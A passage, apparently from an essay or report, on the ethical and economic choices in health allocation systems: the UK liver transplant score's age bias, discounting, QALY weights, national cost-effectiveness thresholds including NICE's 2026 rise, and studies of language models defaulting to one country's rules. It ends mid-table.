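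The cap also makes the score depend less on how long patients survive after a transplant. About 85% of patients survive for five years after the operation, so most groups can expect to live about 4.5 of those years. Since that number hardly varies, the ranking depends mainly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant. The working group recommended ranking patients by benefit, which includes need, but Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need alone.

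The 2024 modelling study that they cite as confirmation of an age bias used records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK list. The researchers combined these records with synthetic data and compared the scores of two age groups. The medians were:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
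|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD is the British measure of liver disease severity, and patients usually need a UKELD of at least 49 to join the transplant list. The two groups were equally ill on that measure, but the older group's allocation score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

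Nearly all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant. The researchers warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may limit the accuracy of that prediction. Better data on waiting patients would correct only part of the problem, because even with a perfect prediction, the cap would still give both groups equal credit for surviving the operation.

The study modelled scores rather than counting who got livers. One consultant had told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three years, and another 285 through other routes, in a statement that Narayanan and colleagues reproduce. So a young patient can reach the top of the list, but it may take longer. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver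 transplant algorithm following longer waits* repeats a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

### The defence of the liver scheme

The main evidence for the scheme comes from Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They simulated allocation by need alone, by survival after transplant alone and by the difference between the two, using records of patients that had not been used to build the models. Allocating by the difference did best when they compared waiting-list deaths and patient life-years. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, survival from listing rose, and survival after transplant did not worsen.

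These are real gains, but they don't settle the dispute about age. A count of waiting-list deaths treats the deaths of a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old as equally bad. A scheme could reduce the count by moving livers towards older patients who are closer to death, which critics accuse this one of doing. The people who object to the cap want the system to count years of life lost, and fewer deaths could still mean more years lost.

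The improvement may have causes other than the score, because the UK moved from regional to national offering at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change and better prediction of need together explain the result. Later figures are less clear. In the years just before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports yearly figures between 6% and 12% since then. Some of those years include the pandemic, when NHS Blood and Transplant temporarily suspended the score.

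NHS Blood and Transplant has since completed a formal review of the scheme. Its *Medical Director Bulletin* announced that the work would move to implementation, and its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported in November 2025 that analysts were examining the effect of the recommendations. The score was still in the rules that took effect in October 2025, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, July 2026) describes it as part of the present scheme.

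Removing the cap requires longer forecasts. Health economists commonly extend survival curves beyond the data by assuming a mathematical shape or using death rates from the general population, so a lifetime horizon is feasible, but its later years rest on assumptions. A lifetime horizon would also tend to put young patients ahead of old ones, which some people would call age discrimination in the other direction. Narayanan and colleagues mention two other remedies. Dropping age from the inputs would be easy to explain, but the system would still not count survival after year five. Constraining the age mix of recipients would address the outcome directly, but somebody would have to decide the right mix.

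### How much later benefits count

A cut-off at five years counts every day before it in full and every day after it at zero. *Discounting* reduces the value of later benefits gradually. At a yearly rate *r*, a benefit that arrives in *t* years is worth:

present value = benefit ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Suppose a system can fund either a programme that yields 10 QALYs in 20 years or one that yields 6 QALYs now, at the same cost. If it discounts future QALYs at 1.5% a year, the later gain is worth about 7.4 QALYs today and the system should fund the later programme, but at 3.5% the gain is worth only about 5.0 and it should fund the earlier one. The two programmes have equal value at a rate of about 2.6%. Both 1.5% and 3.5% are in official use in Britain, so either choice could be presented as standard practice.

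The 2022 edition of the *Green Book*, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, explains where the two rates come from. The general rate of 3.5% is made up of 0.5% for people's preference for having things sooner, 1% for the risk that some catastrophe will wipe out the benefit, and 2% because people will probably be richer later, when an extra pound will matter less to them. The *Green Book* leaves out the 2% for health, which gives 1.5%, because a year of life does not become less valuable to people as they get richer. NICE's 2022 methods manual nonetheless uses 3.5% for both costs and health. It allows 1.5% only in narrow circumstances, such as when a treatment restores people who would otherwise die to nearly full health for a long time.

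Some philosophers would remove the 0.5% as well, arguing that pain in 2046 will hurt as much as pain today. But if a system discounts costs and not health, postponing a programme can make it look like better value. Suppose a programme costs £10m and gains 1,000 QALYs, or £10,000 per QALY. If the system discounts costs at 3.5% and health at zero, waiting a year lowers the cost in today's money to about £9.66m for the same 1,000 QALYs. Each further year of waiting lowers it again, so there is never a best time to start. This is a reason to keep the two rates close, or at least to explain any gap between them. A gap can be reasonable if, for instance, the system also raises the money value of a QALY over time.

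High discount rates lower the priority of vaccination, smoking prevention and most treatment of children, because the benefits come late. Still, discounting reduces late benefits much less than a short time horizon does. At 3.5%, the 30-year-old liver patient's lifetime gain falls from 37 years to about 19 and the 65-year-old's from 11.5 to about 9, so the younger patient still gains more.

### Whose quality-of-life weights

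Researchers usually build a *value set*, the formula behind the quality score in a QALY, by asking members of the public how many years of life they would trade for better health. If someone considers ten years in a certain state of health as good as seven years in full health, that state scores 0.7 for that person. With enough of these judgments, the researchers can estimate a score for every combination of answers on the questionnaire.

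NICE prefers the EQ-5D questionnaire and has for decades used a value set based on data from the early 1990s. In April 2026, NICE (2026) proposed replacing it with a new UK set for the EQ-5D-5L, which offers five levels of answer per question instead of three. NICE said the new set more accurately reflected how people in the UK think about health today, and took comments until 13 May. The proposal came with assessments of its effect on cost-effectiveness results, health inequalities and the number of treatments that would qualify for extra weight because of severity. Changing the value set can therefore alter which treatments pass even when the evidence about their effects stays the same. A system that mixes QALYs from the two sets would favour some treatments merely because of when their benefit was calculated.

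Using the public's values makes sense when the public pays and anyone might become a patient. But people who live with a disability often rate their own lives higher than outsiders do, perhaps because outsiders imagine the loss and overlook how people adapt.

That gap contributes to an old objection to QALYs. Suppose two people will die of the same illness unless they get a treatment that costs £250,000 and gives each of them ten more years. One has used a wheelchair since a spinal injury, and the value set gives her a quality score of 0.7. Her treatment yields 7 QALYs and the other patient's yields 10. At £30,000 per QALY, the system will spend up to £210,000 on her and up to £300,000 on the other patient, so it saves only the other patient. The philosopher John Harris, in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), called this double jeopardy because she already has the disability and is then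 denied treatment because of it. Similar concerns motivated American laws that restrict the use of QALYs.

If the score came from wheelchair users and they put it at 0.85, the limit for her would be £255,000 and she would get the treatment. But the same change would halve the measured benefit of preventing or curing spinal injuries, from 0.3 of a QALY a year to 0.15, and disabled people have reasons to care about both effects.

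Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, defend QALYs by asking what self-interested people would choose if they did not know whether they would be disabled. They argue that such people would favour saving the life they would more want to go on living. This argument is persuasive only if those people care about nothing except their own expected benefit. Someone who also wanted to be assured of equal treatment, whatever their luck, could reasonably reject that choice.

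A more practical reply is that quality weights often help disabled people. A drug that relieves severe pain without lengthening life scores nothing if only years count. Health services also usually judge a treatment by its average result across everyone who would receive it, so a wheelchair user with cancer gets the same drug as other patients. Averaging doesn't help when the illness itself causes the disability, because the low score then applies to the whole group. The protection also disappears when software calculates QALYs for each patient separately, as an individual allocation system would.

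ICER, an American organisation that assesses the value of drugs, reports the *equal value of life years gained* alongside the QALY. This measure counts each added year of life the same for everyone, and it also counts improvements in the quality of years that patients would have lived anyway. It would treat the two patients in the example equally. But it can't distinguish a treatment that gives a patient ten added years in good health from one that gives the same patient ten added years in severe pain. That limitation seems acceptable for a system that decides whose life to save, since a patient's lower quality of life would otherwise count against them. The ordinary QALY is more useful for a system that chooses between treatments for the same patient.

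### Extra weight for severity or age

The liver score gives each extra day of life the same weight, regardless of which patient gains it. NICE, as described earlier, multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for severe conditions, and its definition of severity is also a value choice. NICE compares the QALYs that patients can expect with current treatment to those of healthy people of the same age and sex. The *absolute shortfall* is the number of QALYs lost, and the *proportional shortfall* is the fraction lost. A shortfall of at least 12 QALYs or 85% gets a weight of 1.2, and a shortfall of at least 18 QALYs or 95% gets 1.7. If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one.

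A 30-year-old who has 20 QALYs ahead instead of 40 has lost 20 QALYs, or 50%, and gets a weight of 1.7 because of the absolute shortfall. An 80-year-old who has 0.5 instead of 6 has lost only 5.5 QALYs, but that is 92% of the total, so the proportional shortfall gives a weight of 1.2. Each patient would get no extra weight if only the other measure were used. A designer who copies the multipliers without the definition of severity therefore copies only part of the policy.

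Some people would weight age openly. *An Empirically Informed Analysis of the Ethical Issues Surrounding Split Liver Transplantation* reports interviews in which most of the British patients and staff thought that children should have priority for livers. Many gave a version of the *fair innings* argument, which holds that people who have not yet had a reasonable length of life have a stronger claim than people who have. The argument supports priority for the young even when both patients would gain the same number of years, so it is separate from any claim about horizons. It gives less guidance on ranking a 30-year-old against a 45-year-old, since neither has had a full innings.

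Weights for patients' responsibility for their illness are even harder to set. Narayanan and colleagues report that, according to one doctor, patients found the age bias especially unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease, while older people more often developed it through habits such as drinking. They doubt that any committee would want to decide how large a penalty for alcohol should be. Leaving out the penalty is also a decision, and there are good reasons for it, since records of past drinking are unreliable and alcohol dependence is itself an illness.

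### Whose benefit counts at all

Eligibility rules determine who can receive a resource before the objective compares candidates. In the liver scheme, Group 1 patients, broadly those entitled to NHS care, come before everyone in Group 2. The calculation excludes people whom no doctor has referred for a transplant, so a scheme can look fair to everyone on its list even though the list leaves people out. The effects on families and carers may matter too. A system that includes only benefits to patients does not count the benefit to a daughter who can go back to work because her parent was treated.

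The people in the historical records also affect the result. The liver scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, each built from a different set of patients. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the software therefore predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, and NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022. The fault was hard to see in either model alone, but an auditor can find it by entering the same patient twice, changing only the diagnosis, and comparing the scores.

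### Which rules the objective cannot override

A hard constraint gives one consideration absolute priority over the objective, which no finite welfare weight would guarantee. A waiting super-urgent patient comes before anyone on the ordinary list, even someone who would gain far more days from the liver. If a liver meets the criteria for splitting and a suitable child needs the left part, surgeons must split it, even when an adult wants the whole liver.

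Some constraints mostly reflect anatomy: a liver has to fit, and blood groups have to be compatible. But somebody chose 20 kg as the limit on the difference in weight between donor and patient, so a 50 kg patient cannot get an offer through the score from a 75 kg donor. An auditor should ask for the evidence behind the limit and check who loses offers because of it.

The random draw between the two queues has an ethical basis instead. NHS Blood and Transplant sets the 10% share to match the proportion of new patients who have the less common conditions, so each group gets livers roughly in line with its numbers, regardless of its expected benefit. Of the 4,910 livers that reached this stage outside the first wave of the pandemic, 491 went to the smaller queue, exactly the intended 10%. The draw is a defensible way to treat patients whose benefit the models cannot predict well, but someone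 who read only the formula for the score would not know about it.

Constraints reduce the total benefit a system can achieve, just as a limited budget does. The auditor can measure the reduction by running the system on past cases with and without the rule and comparing the totals. If reserving a tenth of livers for the smaller queue meant losing, say, 5,000 expected days of life a year, as measured by the score, supporters could still defend the rule, and everyone would know the size of the loss.

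## Whose threshold: how the figures differ between countries and over time

Suppose a company sells the same allocation software in several countries. A clinic asks it to choose between two treatments for one group of patients, or to recommend neither. Option X costs $2,000 per patient and gains 0.10 of a QALY. Option Y costs $20,000 and gains 0.40. The software works out the net monetary benefit of each and recommends the higher one, as long as it is above zero:

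| Threshold per QALY | Net benefit of X | Net benefit of Y | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$1,950 | −$19,800 | Neither |
| $33,000 | $1,300 | −$6,800 | X |
| $100,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 | Y |

The lowest figure is close to the top of the range Woods and colleagues estimated for Cambodia. The middle figure is roughly £25,000, the bottom of NICE's present range, and $100,000 is a common American figure. The forecasts of cost and benefit are the same in every row, so the recommendation depends entirely on which country's threshold the software uses.

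The recommendation changes at two thresholds. X becomes worthwhile at $20,000 per QALY, and Y becomes the better choice at $60,000, because moving from X to Y costs another $18,000 and adds 0.30 of a QALY. A developer who divides Y's total cost by its total QALYs will get $50,000 and switch to Y too early. At a threshold of $55,000, Y is worthwhile when judged alone, but X has the higher net benefit ($3,500 against $2,000).

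### Thresholds in current use

Countries differ in what their thresholds are and also in what legal force they have:

| Where | Figure per QALY | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| England (NICE, most new medicines) | £25,000 to £35,000 | April 2026 | Written in NICE's manual at ministers' direction |
| United States | $50,000 in older studies, often $100,000 to $150,000 now | Custom, with no start date | No official figure; a 2010 law bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage |
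| Netherlands | €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000, rising with severity | 2015 | Reference values for official advice on what basic insurance should cover |
| Australia | No fixed figure | – | A committee weighs the cost and effectiveness of each drug |
| Low-income countries | Usually no official figure; by custom, one to three times GDP per person for each DALY averted | Early 2000s | A rule of thumb from the World Health Organization (WHO), with no legal force |

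A *DALY*, or disability-adjusted life year, is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, so averting one is roughly the same as gaining a QALY.

NICE's figure has the most direct effect on spending. No statute contains it, but the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) explains that the NHS in England must fund the treatments NICE recommends in its appraisals, normally within three months. The American figures come from researchers and from organisations such as ICER, and insurers can ignore them. Partly because of the disability objection to QALYs, Congress barred officials from setting a threshold as a price per QALY for Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Any system that allocated Medicare money under a fixed limit would still have an implied threshold.

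The Dutch threshold rises with the severity of the condition, while NICE gives more weight to QALYs gained in severe conditions. The two methods can have the same effect. With NICE's highest severity weight of 1.7, a limit of £35,000 per weighted QALY equals £59,500 per unweighted QALY. The Dutch scale is steeper, since its highest threshold is four times its lowest. A developer who used both the Dutch thresholds and NICE's weights in one system would count severity twice.

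### Estimates for countries without an official figure

Under the WHO rule, an intervention counted as cost-effective if averting a DALY cost less than three times a country's GDP per person, and as very cost-effective if it cost less than GDP per person. According to Woods and colleagues, the rule drew on a 2001 commission's estimates of what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Those estimates, which the commission meant to inform how much countries should invest in health overall, do not measure opportunity cost.

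To estimate that, Woods and colleagues started from England, which had the best evidence: £12,936 per QALY, or $18,609 after adjusting for differences in prices between countries. They then scaled the figure by national income:

local threshold = English threshold × (local income per person ÷ UK income per person)^*ε*

Here *ε* is the percentage by which the threshold rises when income rises by 1%. Without direct evidence for *ε*, the paper borrowed it from studies of how much more people in richer countries will pay to reduce their risk of death. Recent studies put it at 1 or more, and the paper tried several values. The choice makes a large difference to poor countries. For a country with a tenth of the UK's income, *ε* = 1 gives a threshold of about $1,861 and *ε* = 2 gives $186.

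The results for five countries, in 2013 dollars at market exchange rates, were:

| Country | Threshold per QALY | Share of GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi | $3 to $116 | 1% to 51% |
| Cambodia | $44 to $518 | 4% to 51% |
| El Salvador | $422 to $1,967 | 11% to 51% |
| Kazakhstan | $4,485 to $8,018 | about 32% to 59% |
| Luxembourg | $43,092 to $143,342 | 39% to 129% |

The 51% that recurs in the three poorest countries is the UK's share. The formula gives every country that share when *ε* is 1, so the figure is not evidence about health care in Malawi. The method also assumes that the ratio of what people would pay for health to what health costs to produce is the same in every country.

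The estimates are rough but far below the WHO rule. Malawi's GDP per person was about $227 on these figures, so the rule would have allowed spending up to $680 to avert a DALY. Even at the highest of Woods and colleagues' estimates, the same money could have averted almost six DALYs elsewhere.

Pichon-Riviere, Drummond and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the efficiency path to universal health coverage*, took a different approach and produced thresholds for 174 countries. They began with how fast a country's health spending and life expectancy are rising, and asked what new treatments could cost per year of life without pushing spending up faster than that trend. The formula is:

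threshold per life-year = *m* × *H* × *E*

*H* is yearly health spending per person, *E* is life expectancy at the end of the period, and *m* is the proportional rise in spending that goes with one more year of life expectancy. In the paper's example, a middle-income country's life expectancy rises from 75 to 76 while its spending per person rises by 16%, from $549 to $639. If the trend continues, the next year of life expectancy will add 16% of $639, or about $102, to each person's yearly spending throughout a 77-year life. The threshold is the total, roughly $7,872. The QALY version also adjusts for the share of life spent in good health, which makes the figures somewhat higher.

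Pichon-Riviere and colleagues projected the trends by country income level, using World Bank data for 2010 to 2019. The thresholds ranged from $87 per QALY in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to $95,958 in the United States, about 1,100 times as much. In 168 of the 174 countries the threshold was below one year's GDP per person, and in 96% of low-income countries it was below half that amount.

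This method needs only public data, but it estimates the price that would keep a country on its present path, which may be a poor one. The formula uses current spending directly, so a country with expensive health care gets a high threshold even if the expense is mostly waste. The method also assumes that spending can grow. A country with a frozen budget could adopt only treatments that save money, unless it stopped funding something else. The paper proposes a separate threshold for that case.

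Neither study measured what an extra dollar of health spending achieves in a poor country. But they used different data and reached the same broad conclusion, that one to three times GDP per person is too high for almost all low-income countries. A system that still applies the WHO rule there will probably approve treatments when the same money would produce more health if spent on other care.

### How NICE's threshold changed in 2026

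England's NICE had no explicit threshold when the government created it in 1999. In 2004 it adopted an official range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, the range reflected past decisions by NICE's committees and seemed a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access.

NICE's threshold stayed the same for more than 20 years. On 1 December 2025 the government announced a medicines deal with the United States. The US would charge no tariffs on British pharmaceutical exports, for three years according to BMJ Group, and in return the NHS would pay more for new branded medicines. The deal included a higher threshold, but only NICE's board could change it, and the board had to justify any change by its effects on health and social care. Ministers therefore gave themselves the power to direct NICE on the threshold alone. The new range,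 £5,000 higher at each end, took effect in April 2026.

NICE applies the new range only to technology appraisals, which cover most new medicines. Its clinical guidelines still used the old range when it announced the change, and treatments for very rare diseases keep their own, higher range. NICE doesn't routinely reopen old rejections, so a drug it rejected in 2025 at £32,000 per QALY stays rejected unless the company obtains a new appraisal, while a similar drug could pass today. A model trained on NICE's past decisions would learn the old range.

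The government argues, in part, that ministers should decide the threshold. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) calls it a matter of public policy because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments. NICE can judge whether a drug is worth its price to patients, but trade and investment are outside its remit, and voters can hold ministers accountable for the result. The department received 203 responses to its consultation, and many people who gave written answers were concerned about political interference. Three-quarters of respondents opposed letting NICE skip consultation when ministers direct it to change its methods. The government went ahead, arguing that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a threshold ministers had already chosen.

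The rest of the case concerns benefits. NICE expected to approve three to five more medicines or new uses a year. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body, accepts that opportunity cost is real but complains in *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics* that the debate often overlooks the wider economy. Some supporters also argue that a threshold fixed in 2004 should rise with inflation.

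Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, reject the argument that inflation justifies a higher threshold. They argue that the threshold should reflect opportunity cost. Inflation could change that cost, but only evidence about the NHS can show by how much. The existing evidence points to about £13,000 per QALY, which would make even the old range too high. OHE calls the rise a step in the right direction, but in *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* it also asks whether any evidence lay behind the new figures.

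Vallejo-Torres and colleagues point out that a higher threshold can also raise prices without adding any treatment. Suppose a drug will produce 1,000 QALYs and the company would have sold it at £30,000 per QALY. If the company charges £35,000 instead, the NHS pays £5m more for the same health. At £13,000 per QALY, that £5m could have produced about 385 QALYs elsewhere.

Estimates of the total cost vary, partly because they cover different things. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* reports that the government has budgeted for spending on branded medicines to rise by £3.3bn between 2025/26 and 2028/29. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, thought the real figure would be nearer £1bn. Karl Claxton, a health economist at York who led the work behind the £13,000 estimate, put the cost of the higher threshold alone at about £5bn a year once it had taken full effect. The deal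 has an opportunity cost even if, as Streeting said, the government does not cut services to pay for it, because the health department is paying from a budget increase that it could have spent on something else. Edwards cites York research suggesting that £3bn spent on prevention could gain 618,000 QALYs, or about one for every £4,900.

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that spending an extra £1bn a year on medicines would lead to about 4,500 more deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs each year. This seems high by their own evidence, because it implies that the NHS produces a QALY for about £8,300. At £13,000 per QALY, the loss would be about 77,000 QALYs. The estimate also counts only the losses. If the whole £1bn bought new treatments at £35,000 per QALY, patients would gain about 29,000 QALYs, and if it only paid for higher prices, they would gain none. The losses exceed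 the gains in each case, though by very different amounts.

Cross and colleagues gave a larger figure in the *BMJ*, estimating that the deal would cause 229,000 excess deaths by 2036. A published critique, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, argues that this number rests on a contested estimate of opportunity cost, leaves out the deal's benefits, and compares the deal with a situation that was no longer available. The last objection is serious because Britain might have faced tariffs and lost investment if it had refused, and those losses belong in the comparison. Including them requires an estimate of their size, which the government has not published. A health minister told Parliament in March 2026 that there were no plans to release an impact assessment because it contained commercially sensitive information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Drugs*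 (2026).

The first results are favourable but hard to interpret. In July the UK government's *NHS patients get faster access to medicines under new pilots* (2026) credited the change with nine additional approvals, already more than NICE expected in a year. Andrews and Macaulay, in *Have NICE's increased cost-effectiveness thresholds improved technology appraisal outcomes?*, a conference abstract from a consultancy, looked at 54 appraisals between late March and late June. They report that 42.3% ended in a recommendation, compared with 33.0% in 2025. (NICE's own figure of 91% uses a different count; the abstract's total includes appraisals that stopped because the company sent no evidence.)

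Some of this rise may come from decisions that would otherwise have been made earlier. NICE had said it would pause borderline cases until the new range applied, and the recommendation rate fell to 23.3% between the announcement and the start of the new range. A full year of results would help to distinguish a backlog from a lasting change.

On 19 November 2026 the ABPI, which represents the industry that sells the medicines, published its own estimate that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The critics agree that some patients will gain but claim that others will lose more, and a count of people receiving new medicines cannot test that claim, even if the count is right.

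### Different departments of one government

Even within one country, government departments may value health differently. *Resource allocation in public sector programmes* compared government documents on health, transport and the environment in Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Transport and environment departments generally put a higher value on a QALY than health departments did, often several times higher. In England, the transport department was willing to pay up to £70,000 for a QALY when NICE's range was still £20,000 to £30,000.

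Transport departments usually value a prevented death, so to compare the figures the researchers had to divide by remaining life expectancy and adjust for quality of life. They expected the results to be sensitive to those assumptions. The figures are also used differently. NICE uses its threshold to decide whether a drug gets funding, while the transport figure measures how much the public values safety. The department doesn't build every road scheme whose benefits exceed its costs, so its actual cut-off is stricter, though unwritten.

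Part of the gap can therefore be reasonable. In the paper's model, a government has divided its money well if moving £1m from one department to another would not make people better off overall. A road scheme that saves QALYs at the full £70,000 each gains about 14 QALYs per £1m, while the NHS could gain about 67 at £15,000 each, the health department's own estimate. The road scheme is still the better choice if its other benefits, such as shorter journeys, are worth more than the extra 53 QALYs the NHS would gain. If it does nothing except save lives, the money would do more good in the NHS.

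A city council might use one system to choose between safer crossings, cleaner air and more clinic appointments. If each department supplied its own value for a QALY, the system would favour crossings over appointments even when both produced the same health at the same cost. Using one value for all three would fix that, but the council would then need to count each option's other benefits separately, or the system would undervalue anything that mainly saves people time.

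### Choosing a figure for several countries

A developer whose system runs in several countries can use each country's official figure, an estimate of each country's opportunity cost, or one figure everywhere.

Somebody accountable chose the official figure, and a hospital that follows it will treat patients consistently with the rest of its health service. But many countries have no official figure, and the law bars Medicare from using a threshold per QALY as a basis for coverage. An official figure may also have little to do with what the local budget can buy, as the British case shows, and it can change at short notice. Software with £30,000 hard-coded as NICE's upper limit, for example, has been out of date since April 2026.

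Local opportunity-cost estimates show whether a new treatment would leave patients better off overall, but they are imprecise. The top of the range for Malawi is almost 40 times the bottom, and the estimate's starting point comes from England. A developer who uses such an estimate in place of an official threshold is also overruling a government, perhaps correctly, but without a mandate. In a country with a good estimate and a higher official figure, showing the result at both thresholds would at least let the health service see what it loses by using the higher one.

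Using the same threshold in every country fits a strong moral intuition that a year of healthy life matters as much in Malawi as in Luxembourg. A system that pays at most $116 for that year in Malawi and at least $43,000 in Luxembourg seems to value people by their country's income. Local thresholds can also entrench inequality, because a government that has always underfunded health will have a low threshold, and the system will keep refusing treatments that patients elsewhere routinely receive.

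However, a threshold based on opportunity cost reflects how much health the money could buy elsewhere, not what a life is worth. It is low in Malawi because small sums can do a great deal of good there. If the software applied $33,000 per QALY in Malawi, it would approve option X and spend $2,000 to gain 0.10 of a QALY. At $116 per QALY, the same money could have gained about 17 QALYs for other Malawian patients. A uniform figure meant to treat those patients equally would therefore leave them much worse off, and sellers who knew the figure could raise their prices to match. A uniform figure low enough for Malawi would be no better, because it would deny patients in Luxembourg treatments that their health service can afford, and none of the savings would go to Malawi.

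The uniform figure does suit an organisation that can move money between countries, such as an international health fund, because it has one budget and therefore one shadow price. A fund that counted every QALY equally would pay for the cheapest QALYs first, wherever they were. At Malawi's $116 per QALY, $1m would buy about 8,600 QALYs, compared with about 50 at the English estimate. Most of the fund's money would therefore go to poor countries, which is much closer to what critics of local thresholds want.

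The fund would still need a common unit. NICE notes that the value sets behind QALY scores are country-specific, because people in different cultures judge the same state of health differently. If the fund scored each treatment with the local value set, two patients with the same symptoms and improvement could gain different numbers of QALYs. If it used one country's set for everyone, it would impose that country's views on the rest. An average across countries would avoid favouring any one of them, but somebody would have to choose how much weight to give each country.

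## Testing whether a language model assumes one country's rules

An auditor can ask which country a threshold came from when someone has written it into code, but a language model can apply a country's figure without anyone having chosen it. If a hospital asks a model whether a treatment is worth its cost and doesn't name a country, a yes or no answer still implies some price for a QALY. A system's *jurisdictional default* is the country whose rules it applies when nobody has told it which to use.

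### Questions that leave out the country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume*, wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", that named no country, statute or agency. They gave each prompt to four American and three Chinese models, in English and in Chinese. They tested each prompt with no other instructions, with a request to be helpful and concise, and with an order to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses by the country whose rules they described, without knowing which model wrote each one. A second person labelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83%.

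| Instruction | Models | English prompts answered with US rules | Chinese prompts answered with Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | 29.2% | 42.9% |
| None | Chinese | 16.1% | 61.7% |
| Give only one answer | American | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| Give only one answer | Chinese | 81.1% | 46.1% |

Many responses compared several countries or kept to general principles when the models were not told to give one answer. When they were, 74.5% of all responses to English prompts described US rules, and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts described Chinese rules. With this instruction, the Chinese models answered English prompts with US rules even more often than the American models did.

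This is a risk for anyone building an allocation system, because such systems usually need a single answer. If a developer asks for only a number or a yes or no, the model can't compare countries or ask which one the user means.

Every model received the same prompts in both languages, so differences in topic can't explain the result. All seven models showed the pattern, and it held when Wang and Suresh left out any one model or subject area. But they don't claim that language alone causes it. Translation also changes the wording, and the companies that run the models may add hidden instructions about location. The Chinese prompts also contained clues pointing to mainland China. They used simplified characters, which are standard there but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one asked about "administrative reconsideration", the name of a procedure in mainland law.

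A default can also be a good guess, since most people who write in simplified Chinese live in mainland China and need Chinese rules. The guess is wrong for people whose language doesn't match their country, such as a Chinese speaker in Germany who has lost a job.

The problem is rarer in ordinary use. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models on real English questions that people had typed into chatbots. A response failed if it defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms when the question didn't indicate a country. The failure rate was 9.1% without web search and 13.1% with it. Many real questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have the same answer everywhere, which probably explains much of the gap between these rates and Wang and Suresh's. A question about what a health service should pay for a QALY is more like the ones Wang and Suresh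 asked.

### Triage advice in six languages

Researchers can test whether an assumed location explains a change in a model's answers by stating the location. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, did this with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model. The patient was 38 years old, with two weeks of headache, worsening vision and morning nausea. Wong described the case 30 times in each of six languages and counted how often the model recommended the emergency room instead of a doctor's appointment. Wong then added a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

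| Language of the prompt | Emergency room, no location given | Emergency room, patient in the US |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 0% | 46.7% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, averaging between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. When the same model translated the Japanese prompt into English, the emergency-room rate rose from zero to 36.7%, so the Japanese version had not lost the medical details. For the English prompt, placing the patient in Tokyo lowered the rate from 30% to 6.7%, and placing the patient in Mumbai lowered it to zero.

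Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then applies that country's medical habits. The English results fit this well, since adding a US location made little difference and adding a foreign one lowered the rate. But when every patient was in the US, the rates across the six languages ranged from 40% to 96.7%, a wider spread than before. They should have been similar if location were the whole explanation. Language evidently still affected the advice even when the location was given, and the experiment doesn't show why.

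The model's written reasons never mentioned geography, so a doctor who checked them would not have noticed the assumption. Wong tested one model on one set of symptoms and did not compare its advice with doctors' advice, so the results don't show which rate is right. Still, emergency care is scarce, and two patients in the same city could get different advice about using it because one wrote in English and the other in Hindi.

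### When national guidelines conflict

For a suspected stroke, France's health authority recommends an MRI scan, which detects more strokes, while the American College of Radiology recommends a CT scan, which is easier to get quickly. For *Le centrisme américain dans la capacité des grands modèles de langage*, a medical thesis from Lille, Bazerbachi (2026) wrote 30 fictional cases, each built around a conflict like this one between a US guideline and another country's. In March 2025 Bazerbachi gave the cases to an American, a French and a Chinese model. The first prompts mentioned no guideline. Later ones specified which guideline to follow, and some of these also allowed a web search or included the guideline's full text.

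| | GPT-o3 (US) | Mistral Large (France) | DeepSeek R1 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
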